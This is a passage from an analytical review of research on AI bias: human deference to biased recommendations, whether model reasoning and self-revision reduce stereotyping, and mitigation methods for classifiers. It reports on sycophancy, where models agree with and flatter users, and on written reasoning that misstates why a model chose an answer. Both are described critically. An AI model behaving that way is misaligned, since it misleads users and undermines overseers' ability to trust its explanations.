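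Participants made their first decision without help. They then saw recommendations from a simulated system with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias, in random order. The researchers set the moderate level by measuring the preferences of three real language models, and for some participants they reversed the direction. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, were:

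| Recommendations | How often the system favoured white candidates | How often people chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Wilson told HR Dive that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious. But even when the system recommended candidates of only one race, people still followed its preference in 85–91% of decisions across high- and low-status jobs, though they deviated from it significantly. Their decisions were far more biased than those of people working alone, and as biased as the system's or slightly less so.

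The study's design made the recommendations easy to follow. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the system break a tie, and the forced two-to-one split turned even a weak preference into a decision. Recruiters with a strong reason to prefer a rejected candidate might resist more. But close calls are common in hiring, and a human reviewer would provide little protection against the system's bias in those cases.

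### Summaries that change the message

A system can influence a decision without recommending anything. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that language models changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.4% of cases, for example by making a critical review sound neutral. They also report that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review.

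According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%.

The larger problem is that the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only 1.4–2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews across four models turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6–21%, which seems more likely to discourage buyers than to attract them.

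The experiment therefore shows that a distorted summary can change what people intend to buy, but not that summaries generally raise sales by anywhere near 32 points. It is also weak evidence that people defer to AI, because readers would presumably also be more likely to buy the headset if a person had rewritten a bad review as a good one.

### Did forecasters absorb the models' errors?

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether people adopted a bias from AI or already had it. Spiro looked for AI influence on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events, in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. A forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen had an error of +0.7.

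All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. However, the measure exaggerates similarity because it compares every forecaster with the same outcomes. For example, two people who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors.

To see whether people had moved towards the models, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did shift in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models could both have been approaching the truth, so Spiro separated the two influences:

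change in crowd forecast = b₀ + b₁ · (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ · (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

Here b₁ measures movement towards the truth, and b₂ measures any additional pull towards the models. The estimate for b₁ was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate for b₂ was 0.023, which wasn't significant. If the crowd had been at 40% and the models at 70%, this b₂ would have moved the crowd 0.7 percentage points towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 points away from them to 2.2 points towards them. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimate.

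Spiro then compared the average errors in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, for instance, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. ChatGPT can't have caused errors that people made before it existed, so Spiro concludes that models inherited human biases from their training data. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas one would expect it to rise if people were copying the models.

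Inheritance could plausibly explain the early resemblance, although shared outcomes may account for part of it. If unusually few technology questions ended in "yes", both people and models would look too optimistic about technology. The later drop could easily have arisen by chance, because it rests on five subjects and 60 questions, only six of them about health.

The study is also a poor test of whether people adopt AI errors today. Its "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023 onward, when ChatGPT was two months old and none of the three tested models was available. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, because their own forecasts were more accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared error, was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. A model that inherits its bias from people can still pass it on, as Glickman and Sharot's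 network did when it learned a bias from one group and passed a stronger version to another.

### Automation bias and how to reduce it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when one's own judgement or other information contradicts it. This weakens the case for using human oversight as a safeguard, and Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that current rules rely on such oversight too readily. Experience and scepticism may not prevent automation bias. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who doubted AI could still accept its inconsistent advice.

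Requiring people to decide before they see a system's answer makes them form their own view, but they can still adopt its bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, yet they changed a third of their answers when the network disagreed, and their initial answers gradually drifted toward the network's. A firm that has recruiters record a decision before they see the system's can measure how often they change their minds, but over time the recorded decisions might no longer be independent of the system. Because everyone in these experiments answered first, the results can't show how much worse people would have done if they hadn't.

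The evidence on warnings is indirect. Telling people that the network's answers came from a person halved the rate at which they switched, from 33% to 17%, so a message that lowers trust in a system can probably reduce its influence. But a general warning would also make people learn less from an accurate system. A warning about a specific bias might work better. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on hiring recommendations once they noticed the bias.

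People may mainly notice the biases they expect. In Wilson's experiment, some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. Their choices differed from those made without recommendations by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were 45 points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the system recommended only the other group.

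Wilson and colleagues also tested something close to bias training. In half the conditions, participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, and in the other half they took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training. Taking it first shifted choices away from the stereotypes by about 13 points. The overall effect was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons were. The shift didn't clearly depend on which recommendations people saw, so the test may have changed their views of the candidates without making them less reliant on the system.

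Training could also teach people about AI itself. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who used a politically biased model shifted towards its views, even when they supported the opposing party. The effect was slightly smaller among those who already knew more about AI. The correlation is weak, and these people may differ in other ways, so it doesn't show that a course would help.

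Explanations have mixed results. Wilson and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped more on difficult tasks, and others in which the benefit depended on the kind of explanation. An explanation helps only if it lets the reader check the answer. A fluent paragraph in favour of the wrong candidate could make the reader more likely to choose that candidate.

### Models that confirm a user's view

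A model can also strengthen a bias by agreeing with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy, and preference training can encourage it. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers were common across leading models. Such answers could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and increase their trust in the model and dependence on it.

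Sycophancy is hard to correct through user feedback because people prefer the answers that harm their judgement. Dohnány et al. propose that longer conversations can create a loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's cognitive biases reinforce each other. They are mainly concerned about vulnerable users, for whom they think the loop could contribute to psychiatric illness. Their account is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

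Unlike the bias in Glickman and Sharot's network, sycophancy has no fixed direction. If a model makes supporters of a policy more supportive and opponents more opposed, the average opinion may not change. A study that tracks only the average, or a crowd's median forecast as Spiro's did, could miss this effect. Researchers would need to compare each person's view before and after using the model.

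## Whether reasoning and self-correction reduce bias

People often follow a biased system instead of correcting it, so some researchers have tried to get language models to correct themselves. They use the word "reflection" for three procedures. In written reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In revision, it answers first and is then asked to check its answer. In self-correction training, a developer trains it on examples of corrected mistakes so that it makes fewer mistakes or fixes them when asked. A result about one procedure is weak evidence about the others.

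The argument that reasoning could reduce bias comes from psychology. People quickly associate "nurse" with women, but they can override the association when they stop to think. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, expected something similar in language models, which learn associations from words that often occur together. They cite tests in which written reasoning made models worse at learning patterns in strings of letters, just as talking through the task makes people worse at it. Reasoning might therefore also weaken learned stereotypes.

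One reason to doubt that reasoning reduces bias is that a model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and everything written so far. If an early step contains a stereotype, every later step has it as input, and the model may go on to justify it.

Whether reasoning reduces bias depends on how often it starts with a stereotype and how often later steps correct it. Suppose a model gives biased answers 15% of the time without reasoning. With reasoning, it starts with a stereotype 20% of the time, and 70% of those cases end in a biased answer, compared with 5% of the others. The total is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 18%, so reasoning increases bias. If later steps corrected enough of the stereotyped starts that only 30% ended in a biased answer, the total would be 10%, lower than without reasoning.

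### The word association test

Apsel and Jones used a test from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The prompt lists words such as "physics" and "literature" in random order, and the model has to write one of two group words, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. The score is

(share of the words given to the first group that fit its stereotype) + (share of the words given to the second group that fit its stereotype) − 1

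In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, −1 means every pairing reverses it, and 0 means there is no pattern.

Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, averaged over eight models. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Yet on BBQ, GPT-4 declined to guess on 98% of the questions that lacked the necessary information. Later models show the same pattern. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with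 "cisgender".

The baseline for this test is an even split, not human judgement. The version for people measures how fast they press keys, so its scores aren't comparable, and the test can't show that models amplify human associations. It's also unclear whether zero is the ideal score, since Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

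The score is more worrying if it predicts decisions. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 take the association test and then make a related choice, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. A one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by about 2.7. If a model with a score of 0 made stereotyped choices half the time, one with a score of 1 would make them 73% of the time. However, the choices closely matched the word lists and came in the same prompt, so the link to ordinary decisions is probably weaker.

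### Word associations with and without reasoning

Apsel and Jones ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. They switched a reasoning setting on or off for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and added an instruction to reason step by step for Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such setting. For OpenAI, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
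|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

About 79% of Claude's pairings fitted the stereotype without reasoning and 59% with it, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The Claude result is the best evidence that reasoning can help, because only the reasoning setting changed. The drop for OpenAI could partly reflect other differences between GPT-4.1 and o3. The small changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant.

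A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Some words are neutral in meaning but usually appear alongside positive or negative ones. For example, "causes" often appears with "damage", and "restores" with "health". Apsel and Jones asked the models to pair such words with pleasant and unpleasant ones. Without reasoning, the models showed the expected associations, and reasoning didn't significantly change them for any model. The scores for Claude and the OpenAI models rose slightly with reasoning.

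This counts against the simple idea that reasoning weakens all learned associations, since it should then have weakened these too. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead brings in values that developers taught the model, which cover race and gender but not associations with the word "restore".

The results for individual stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt, followed by gender and careers. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone and body weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" also have everyday meanings unrelated to people. But the models may have recognised a bias test more easily when they reasoned about it, in which case the lower scores might not mean less bias in a hiring decision. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that bias could remain in forms their test doesn't measure.

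### Reasoning in multiple-choice tests

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), Pearman, Osborne and colleagues found much less benefit. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on gender questions from four benchmarks. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer, and an option such as "Cannot be determined", which was always correct. The models answered either directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step."

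Reasoning raised the share of correct answers in ten of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in two. The table shows the two largest gains and the three largest losses.

| Model | Benchmark | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BBQ | 43% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | BBQ | 64% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | StereoSet | 82% | 75% |
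| Qwen2.5 32B | StereoSet | 78% | 69% |
| QwQ (32B, trained to reason) | SocioEconomicQA | 85% | 68% |

Pearman and colleagues also report a bias score, the difference between stereotyped and opposite answers, which can be misleading on its own. Qwen2.5 32B scored −1 on BBQ although it answered "Cannot be determined" 99.9% of the time. A score of −1 is possible only if those answers are excluded, so it was based on a handful of questions.

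If the score works the same way for Qwen2.5 7B on StereoSet, reasoning improved it from 0.66 to 0.42 even though stereotyped answers rose from 15% to 18% of all questions. The score improved only because opposite answers, which were also wrong, rose faster. QwQ's stereotyped answers on the same benchmark rose from 24% to 31%.

Pearman and colleagues trained probes, small networks, to predict from a model's internal state which kind of answer it would give. Most probes succeeded, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers conclude that gender bias remains in the models and that reasoning changes only their surface behaviour.

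That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A probe that predicts a model's answer shows that the model's internal state contains information about that answer, which would also be true of a model that always answered fairly for good reasons. The researchers also warn that leaks between the probes' training and test data may have inflated the results. Still, the probe results give no sign that reasoning removes the bias.

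Pearman and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from memory, because one model's reasoning reproduced BBQ text that wasn't in the prompt. They describe SocioEconomicQA as the only benchmark newer than all the models' training data, and explicit statements of bias appeared only there. But memory can't explain all of the improvement, because four of the five models gave the correct answer more often on SocioEconomicQA than on the older StereoSet, both with and without reasoning.

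### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies measure different abilities, so a model could improve at one without improving at the other. In the word association test, the model has to assign every word to a group, and it can lower its score by spreading the words evenly. In Pearman's tests, it has to recognise that the question has no answer.

Model size doesn't explain these results well, even though Pearman's models are small and the ones that improved most in Apsel and Jones's test are large commercial systems. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and didn't improve at all, whereas Pearman's biggest gains came from models with 7 and 8 billion. Those two had the most room to improve, because without reasoning they gave the correct answer less often than the other three on every benchmark.

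Whether a model was trained to reason or only instructed to may matter more than its size, but it doesn't fully explain the results. In both studies, Llama was only instructed to reason, while Claude and o3 were trained to. Gemini and QwQ were also trained to reason, yet they showed little benefit or got worse. The most likely remaining difference is what each developer taught its model about bias, which outsiders can't see.

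The studies are therefore compatible. Reasoning can greatly reduce bias in some models on some tests, but it doesn't do so reliably, as Wu and colleagues also found in the hiring game.

### How bias builds up in written reasoning

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models with ordinary chatbots from the same families. All the models wrote out their reasoning. On BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer, the reasoning models were less accurate and more biased. The largest reasoning model was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary chatbot from its family.

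However, the reasoning models were more accurate when the text did contain the answer, at 95.4% against 89.7% for the same pair. They may have been more inclined to settle on a definite answer, which would explain both results. The models in each pair also differed in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

Luo and colleagues then stopped two of the reasoning models from reasoning by starting their answers with a statement that they had finished thinking. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell from 84% to 26% in one model and from 79% to 64% in the other, and both became more biased. These models depend on reasoning, as one would expect given their training, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning would make an ordinary chatbot fairer.

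Three annotators read the reasoning behind 300 wrong answers. In 85% of cases, the reasoning repeated a stereotype that the text didn't support, and in 74% it included invented or irrelevant details. In one example, a grandfather and granddaughter were booking a taxi on a phone. The model first concluded that there was no way to tell who was uncomfortable with the phone, but then made assumptions about age and technology and chose the grandfather.

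The annotators read only wrong answers, so it isn't clear how often the same faults appear before correct ones. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, but the correlations between length and correctness were weak, at about −0.2. Accuracy fell sharply when the reasoning changed direction three or more times with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Difficult questions could cause both the changes of direction and the errors, so cutting the reasoning short might not help.

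### Flagging a stereotype without correcting it

A more direct test is to plant a stereotype in a model's reasoning and see whether the model corrects it. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to begin their reasoning with a biased statement, such as "a chief executive needs to be dominant, so the male candidate is suitable", and then let them continue on their own. Accuracy fell in every model, by 11.6 points in one.

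The continuation included a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 12% to 33% of cases, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the model had detected a problem. Even then, the model usually went on to justify the stereotype and reached a biased conclusion. This may overstate how often the model detects a problem without correcting it, because "But" can also introduce an ordinary qualification.

Planted stereotypes might exaggerate the problem, so Feng and colleagues also examined reasoning they hadn't altered. Qwen3 8B answered 1,000 BBQ questions and got 89 wrong. Its reasoning contained a stereotyped step in only 26 of these errors (29%), so at most those 26 could have come from the model justifying a stereotype visible in its reasoning. Luo and colleagues found a much higher share, 85%, probably because the models and definitions differed.

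### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model's error can come from bias even when its written reasoning shows no stereotype, because that reasoning may not include the cause of the answer. The answer depends on the prompt as well as the reasoning, so a name in the prompt can influence the answer directly. The name can also influence which reasons the model writes down.

Suppose a firm asks a model to choose between two applicants, Ben and Julia. The model chooses Ben and cites his leadership experience. When the firm swaps the names on the two résumés, the model chooses Ben again, this time citing the technical skills on the other résumé. Both explanations sound reasonable and match the résumé, but the name decided both choices.

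Pearman and colleagues found more obvious mismatches between reasoning and answers. Three of them labelled 257 samples of reasoning and trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Reasoning that led to a biased answer was logically coherent about as often as reasoning that led to a correct one, and some biased answers contradicted the reasoning before them. They also cite an earlier finding by Turpin and colleagues that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

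Reading a model's reasoning can still reveal an explicit stereotype, but finding none is weak evidence that the decision was fair. Paired prompts, as in the résumé experiments, are a better check.

### Asking a model to revise its answer

If reasoning beforehand is unreliable, a developer can ask the model to check its answer afterwards, but the model may not find anything wrong. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to moderate its own responses, it largely failed to detect their bias. By contrast, *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT completed one of Bai's word lists and, when asked "could you be wrong?", immediately pointed out the bias in its answer. This is a single example, and the question suggests that the answer may contain an error.

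A model must also correct a bias after detecting it. Feng and colleagues asked four models to correct their answers on eight benchmarks, six for fairness and two for science and mathematics, and each model's average accuracy fell.

| Model | Average before revision | Average after revision | BBQ before | BBQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4 | 63.7 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
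| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.4 | 70.9 | 90.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.5 | 64.0 | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 | 42.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |

Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, since a model can lose points by refusing to answer or by abandoning a correct answer. Revision sometimes raised accuracy. On UnQover, another fairness benchmark, Llama's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 57.8%.

A more specific request worked better. Luo and colleagues gave models definitions of the two faults they had found, repeated stereotypes and irrelevant details, and asked them to check their reasoning for both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had lost accuracy in Feng's test, but here its accuracy on BBQ's unanswerable questions rose from 84.3% to 91.0%, and its bias score fell from 6.6 to 3.3. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 86.2% to 84.3%. Some of this trade-off would be expected from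 a more cautious model.

Part of the gain may also come from giving the model another attempt. When Luo and colleagues had it answer several times and took the most common answer, without any review, accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose to 88.4%. That increase is more than half of the improvement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, studied how revision affects different groups. They gave four models (7 or 8 billion parameters each) descriptions of a person that combined twelve attributes, such as tall or short and Christian or Muslim. After the models judged whether the description matched common expectations, the researchers asked them to make sure their understanding was unbiased. The researchers used the models' internal states to estimate how pleasant or unpleasant the word "person"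 was in each description.

After the request, the variance of this estimate across descriptions fell by 73% to 88% on average, depending on the model. But when Zhang and colleagues compared groups one pair at a time, the gap shrank in only 53% to 70% of cases. They conclude that revision can amplify bias against particular groups.

The measure makes that conclusion less certain. It divides the gap between two groups by the overall spread of the estimates, which revision also reduces. If the variance falls by 75%, the spread halves, so a gap that shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6 on the original scale appears to grow from 1.0 to 1.2.

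The models' answers are clearer evidence of unequal treatment. Llama 3 8B initially judged many descriptions to contradict common expectations. After the request, it changed that judgment to "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of those about heterosexual people, but only 48.1% of those about homosexual people.

### Why repeated revision can inflate a model's ratings

Some systems repeat a cycle in which a model rates its draft, rewrites it, and keeps the new version if it rates that version higher. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how the ratings change as the cycle repeats. They define self-bias as a model's average rating of its own text minus the text's true quality. This bias is statistical and does not concern social groups.

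In one experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini translated sentences from Yoruba into English, revised them ten times, and scored their own translations on a scale from −25 to 0 (perfect). Compared with a human rater's scores, GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by 8.1 points and its final versions by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The translations became more fluent but not measurably more accurate.

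In one example, a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic became one about rats that had developed diabetes. The human rater gave both the first draft and the second revision −11, while GPT-4's own rating rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

A model that keeps only its highest-rated drafts can overrate its output even if its ratings are right on average. Suppose two drafts are equally good, and the model independently rates each one either 5 points too high or 5 points too low, with equal probability. If it keeps the draft with the higher rating, that rating is too high 75% of the time, so the kept draft is overrated by 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points on average. The overrating grows with the number of drafts. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B pick the best of 32 translations instead of producing just one, its overrating rose from 8.8 points to 20.9.

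An outside check solved much of the problem. Another program compared each translation with a correct one and marked the errors without correcting them, and the model's translations improved over successive rounds. These models are old, and the largest version of Llama 2 already showed less of the effect than the smaller ones. Social bias is harder to check by comparison, because there is often no correct answer. A model that repeatedly revises a job reference and rates its fairness could give it higher ratings without making it fairer.

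### Training a model to correct itself

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

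The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's correction rate when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's messages and 28% of the same errors in its own answers has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645, so they often failed to correct errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message.

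Tsui traced this to the training data. Most answers in the usual training collections contain no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction, while answers written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training on only 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Simply adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%.

These results concern arithmetic and logic, where a second attempt can produce a provably correct answer. In Feng's test, models sometimes wrote "Wait" after a stereotype and still defended it. Planted errors may also make the blind spot look more important than it is. When Tsui took models' own errors and attributed them to the user, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them.

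Feng and colleagues developed a training method for social bias, also called Self-Debias, and applied it to Qwen3 8B in three stages. First, they trained the model on BBQ questions with explanations written by GPT-4o, teaching it both to give an unbiased answer directly and to correct a biased answer when asked.

The second stage is a form of preference training that leaves the sound beginning of the reasoning alone and changes only what follows the first biased step. For each example, it calculates a margin:

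r = β · ln(new probability of the unbiased ending / old probability) − β · ln(new probability of the biased ending / old probability)

With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the unbiased ending and halving that of the biased one gives a margin of 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14. Training increases the margins, but a model could achieve a high average by improving only on easy examples. Feng and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on

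J = (sum of the margins)² / (number of examples × sum of the squared margins)

Two examples with margins of 0.2 each give J = 1, while margins of 0.3 and 0.1 give J = 0.8. The average margin is the same in both cases, but the penalty favours the even split, which pushes training towards the harder examples.

In the third stage, the model generates its own training data from 5,000 unlabelled questions. It starts from a planted stereotype, revises its answer several times, and keeps the last version only if the answer has stopped changing. Without this filter, results got worse from round to round. However, a stable answer can still be wrong, since a model can settle on a mistake.

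The three training stages together raised average accuracy on the eight benchmarks from 77.5% to 81.7%. The first stage alone brought it to 80.6%, so most of the gain came from ordinary training on good examples. Asking the trained model to revise its answers raised the average slightly, to 82.1%, whereas before training, the same request had lowered it by 13.5 points. The later stages and the revision request together added only 1.5 points, but the model no longer replaced good answers with worse ones when asked to check them. The same training raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 52.3% to 81.4%.

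On the 1,000 BBQ questions without planted stereotypes, Qwen3 8B's errors fell from 89 to 26. Errors with a stereotyped step in the reasoning fell from 26 to 6, and errors without one fell almost as sharply, from 63 to 20. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than interrupting stereotypes visible in the reasoning, such as learning when a BBQ question has no answer. Results were more mixed on fairness benchmarks that Feng and colleagues had not used for training. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 65.8% on one about credit decisions and from 68.8% to 71.2% on CrowS-Pairs, but fell from 72.4% to 72.1% on CEB-Jigsaw.

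## Correcting classifiers through data, training and cut-offs

Developers can correct a classifier more directly than a chatbot's reasoning because a classifier gives each case a label or a score. They can measure the gap between groups and change the step that produces it. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) sorts bias-mitigation methods by whether they change the data, the model's training, or its predictions afterwards. Some methods use group labels only in training, so the finished model can handle people whose group is unknown, while others need each person's group when the decision is made.

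### Weighting the training cases

Reweighing keeps the data as they are but makes some cases count more during training. Each case gets the weight

weight = P(group) · P(label) / P(group, label)

Each person's weight is the share of people who would have their combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share who actually have it. Suppose a firm's managers interviewed 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Half the applicants are men and 40% of all applicants got an interview, so under independence 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of applicants would be interviewed men. The actual share is 25%, so each interviewed man gets a weight of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

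| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, interviewed | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Men, not interviewed | 50 | 1.20 | 60 |
| Women, interviewed | 30 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Women, not interviewed | 70 | 0.86 | 60 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group got an interview. During training, the program multiplies each case's error by its weight. The developer must know the group of every training case, but can use the finished model without knowing an applicant's group.

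Equal rates in the weighted data don't guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions. If a degree helps both men and women get interviews, and more men have one, a model that learns to give weight to degrees will still favour men. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a related result by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies.

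Reweighing also assumes that the link between group and label is a fault in the data. That is plausible when the labels record managers' choices. But if the labels record loan repayments and one group repays less often, the model learns the wrong repayment rates from the reweighted data.

### Creating missing examples

Weights don't help much when a group has almost no examples of some label, because giving those few examples more weight doesn't show the model any new wording. In the Californian science tests that Wang and colleagues studied, for example, only 3.76% of English language learners' answers got the top score on the median question.

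BRIDGE creates extra training examples by having GPT-4o combine the style of a real answer by a language learner with the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by another student. A small model trained to tell real answers from synthetic ones then removes the unconvincing results. BRIDGE requires labels showing which training answers came from language learners, but the finished scoring model doesn't need this information about new students.

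Wang and colleagues tested the method on five questions, using only 1% of the training answers to imitate a small exam. They added 20 top-scoring answers by language learners, obtained in one of four ways, and trained each model ten times. The table shows how much the models widened the gap in top scores between other students and language learners relative to human scores, averaged over the five questions.

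| Added answers | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Copies of existing answers | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 1.31 |
| Real answers from other language learners | 0.90 |
| BRIDGE | 0.67 |

With BRIDGE, amplification fell on four questions and rose slightly on the other, from 1.56 to 1.70 points. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 points at most. It is safer to conclude that BRIDGE did about as well as real answers than that it did better, because on most questions the methods differed by about as much as results varied between runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surprising advantage in their results arose because the synthetic answers separate content from style more clearly.

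BRIDGE depends on separating what a student knows from how the student writes. That separation is reasonable for a short science answer, but not for an essay exam where the writing also counts toward the grade.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training changes how the model learns. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor estimates the label, such as a person's income bracket, and the adversary tries to work out the person's group from the predictor's output. In simplified form, training adjusts the predictor to minimise

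prediction loss − α · adversary's loss

The adversary's loss is high when it predicts the group badly, so the predictor improves its total by giving outputs that reveal little about the group. The developer uses α to set how much accuracy to give up for this. If the adversary receives only the output, training pushes towards equal selection rates. If it also receives the true label, it can use only differences between people with the same label, so training pushes towards equal error rates.

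The method needs group labels for the training cases but not for new ones. One weakness is that a poorly trained adversary may fail to identify the group even though the output still reveals it.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so small groups, such as waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, have little influence. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on this dataset, instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

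The program gives each group a weight. At each update, it multiplies the weight by exp(η · the group's loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, one update with a step size of 1 changes their weights to 0.31 and 0.69. The program requires a group label for every training image, which in this case means labels for both the bird and the background.

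The method can fail in a large network that has memorised its training data. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so reweighting the groups has little effect, even if the network still misclassifies new images of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to combine the method with a strong penalty on large network weights or stop training early, although longer training can help an ordinary network fit a small minority.

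### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling every training image by group is expensive. Last-layer retraining is a cheaper way to correct how much weight a network gives to features it has already learned. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on data that wasn't used in the first round. In the standard version, deep feature reweighting, this second dataset has the same number of examples from each group, and the developer needs group labels only for this smaller set.

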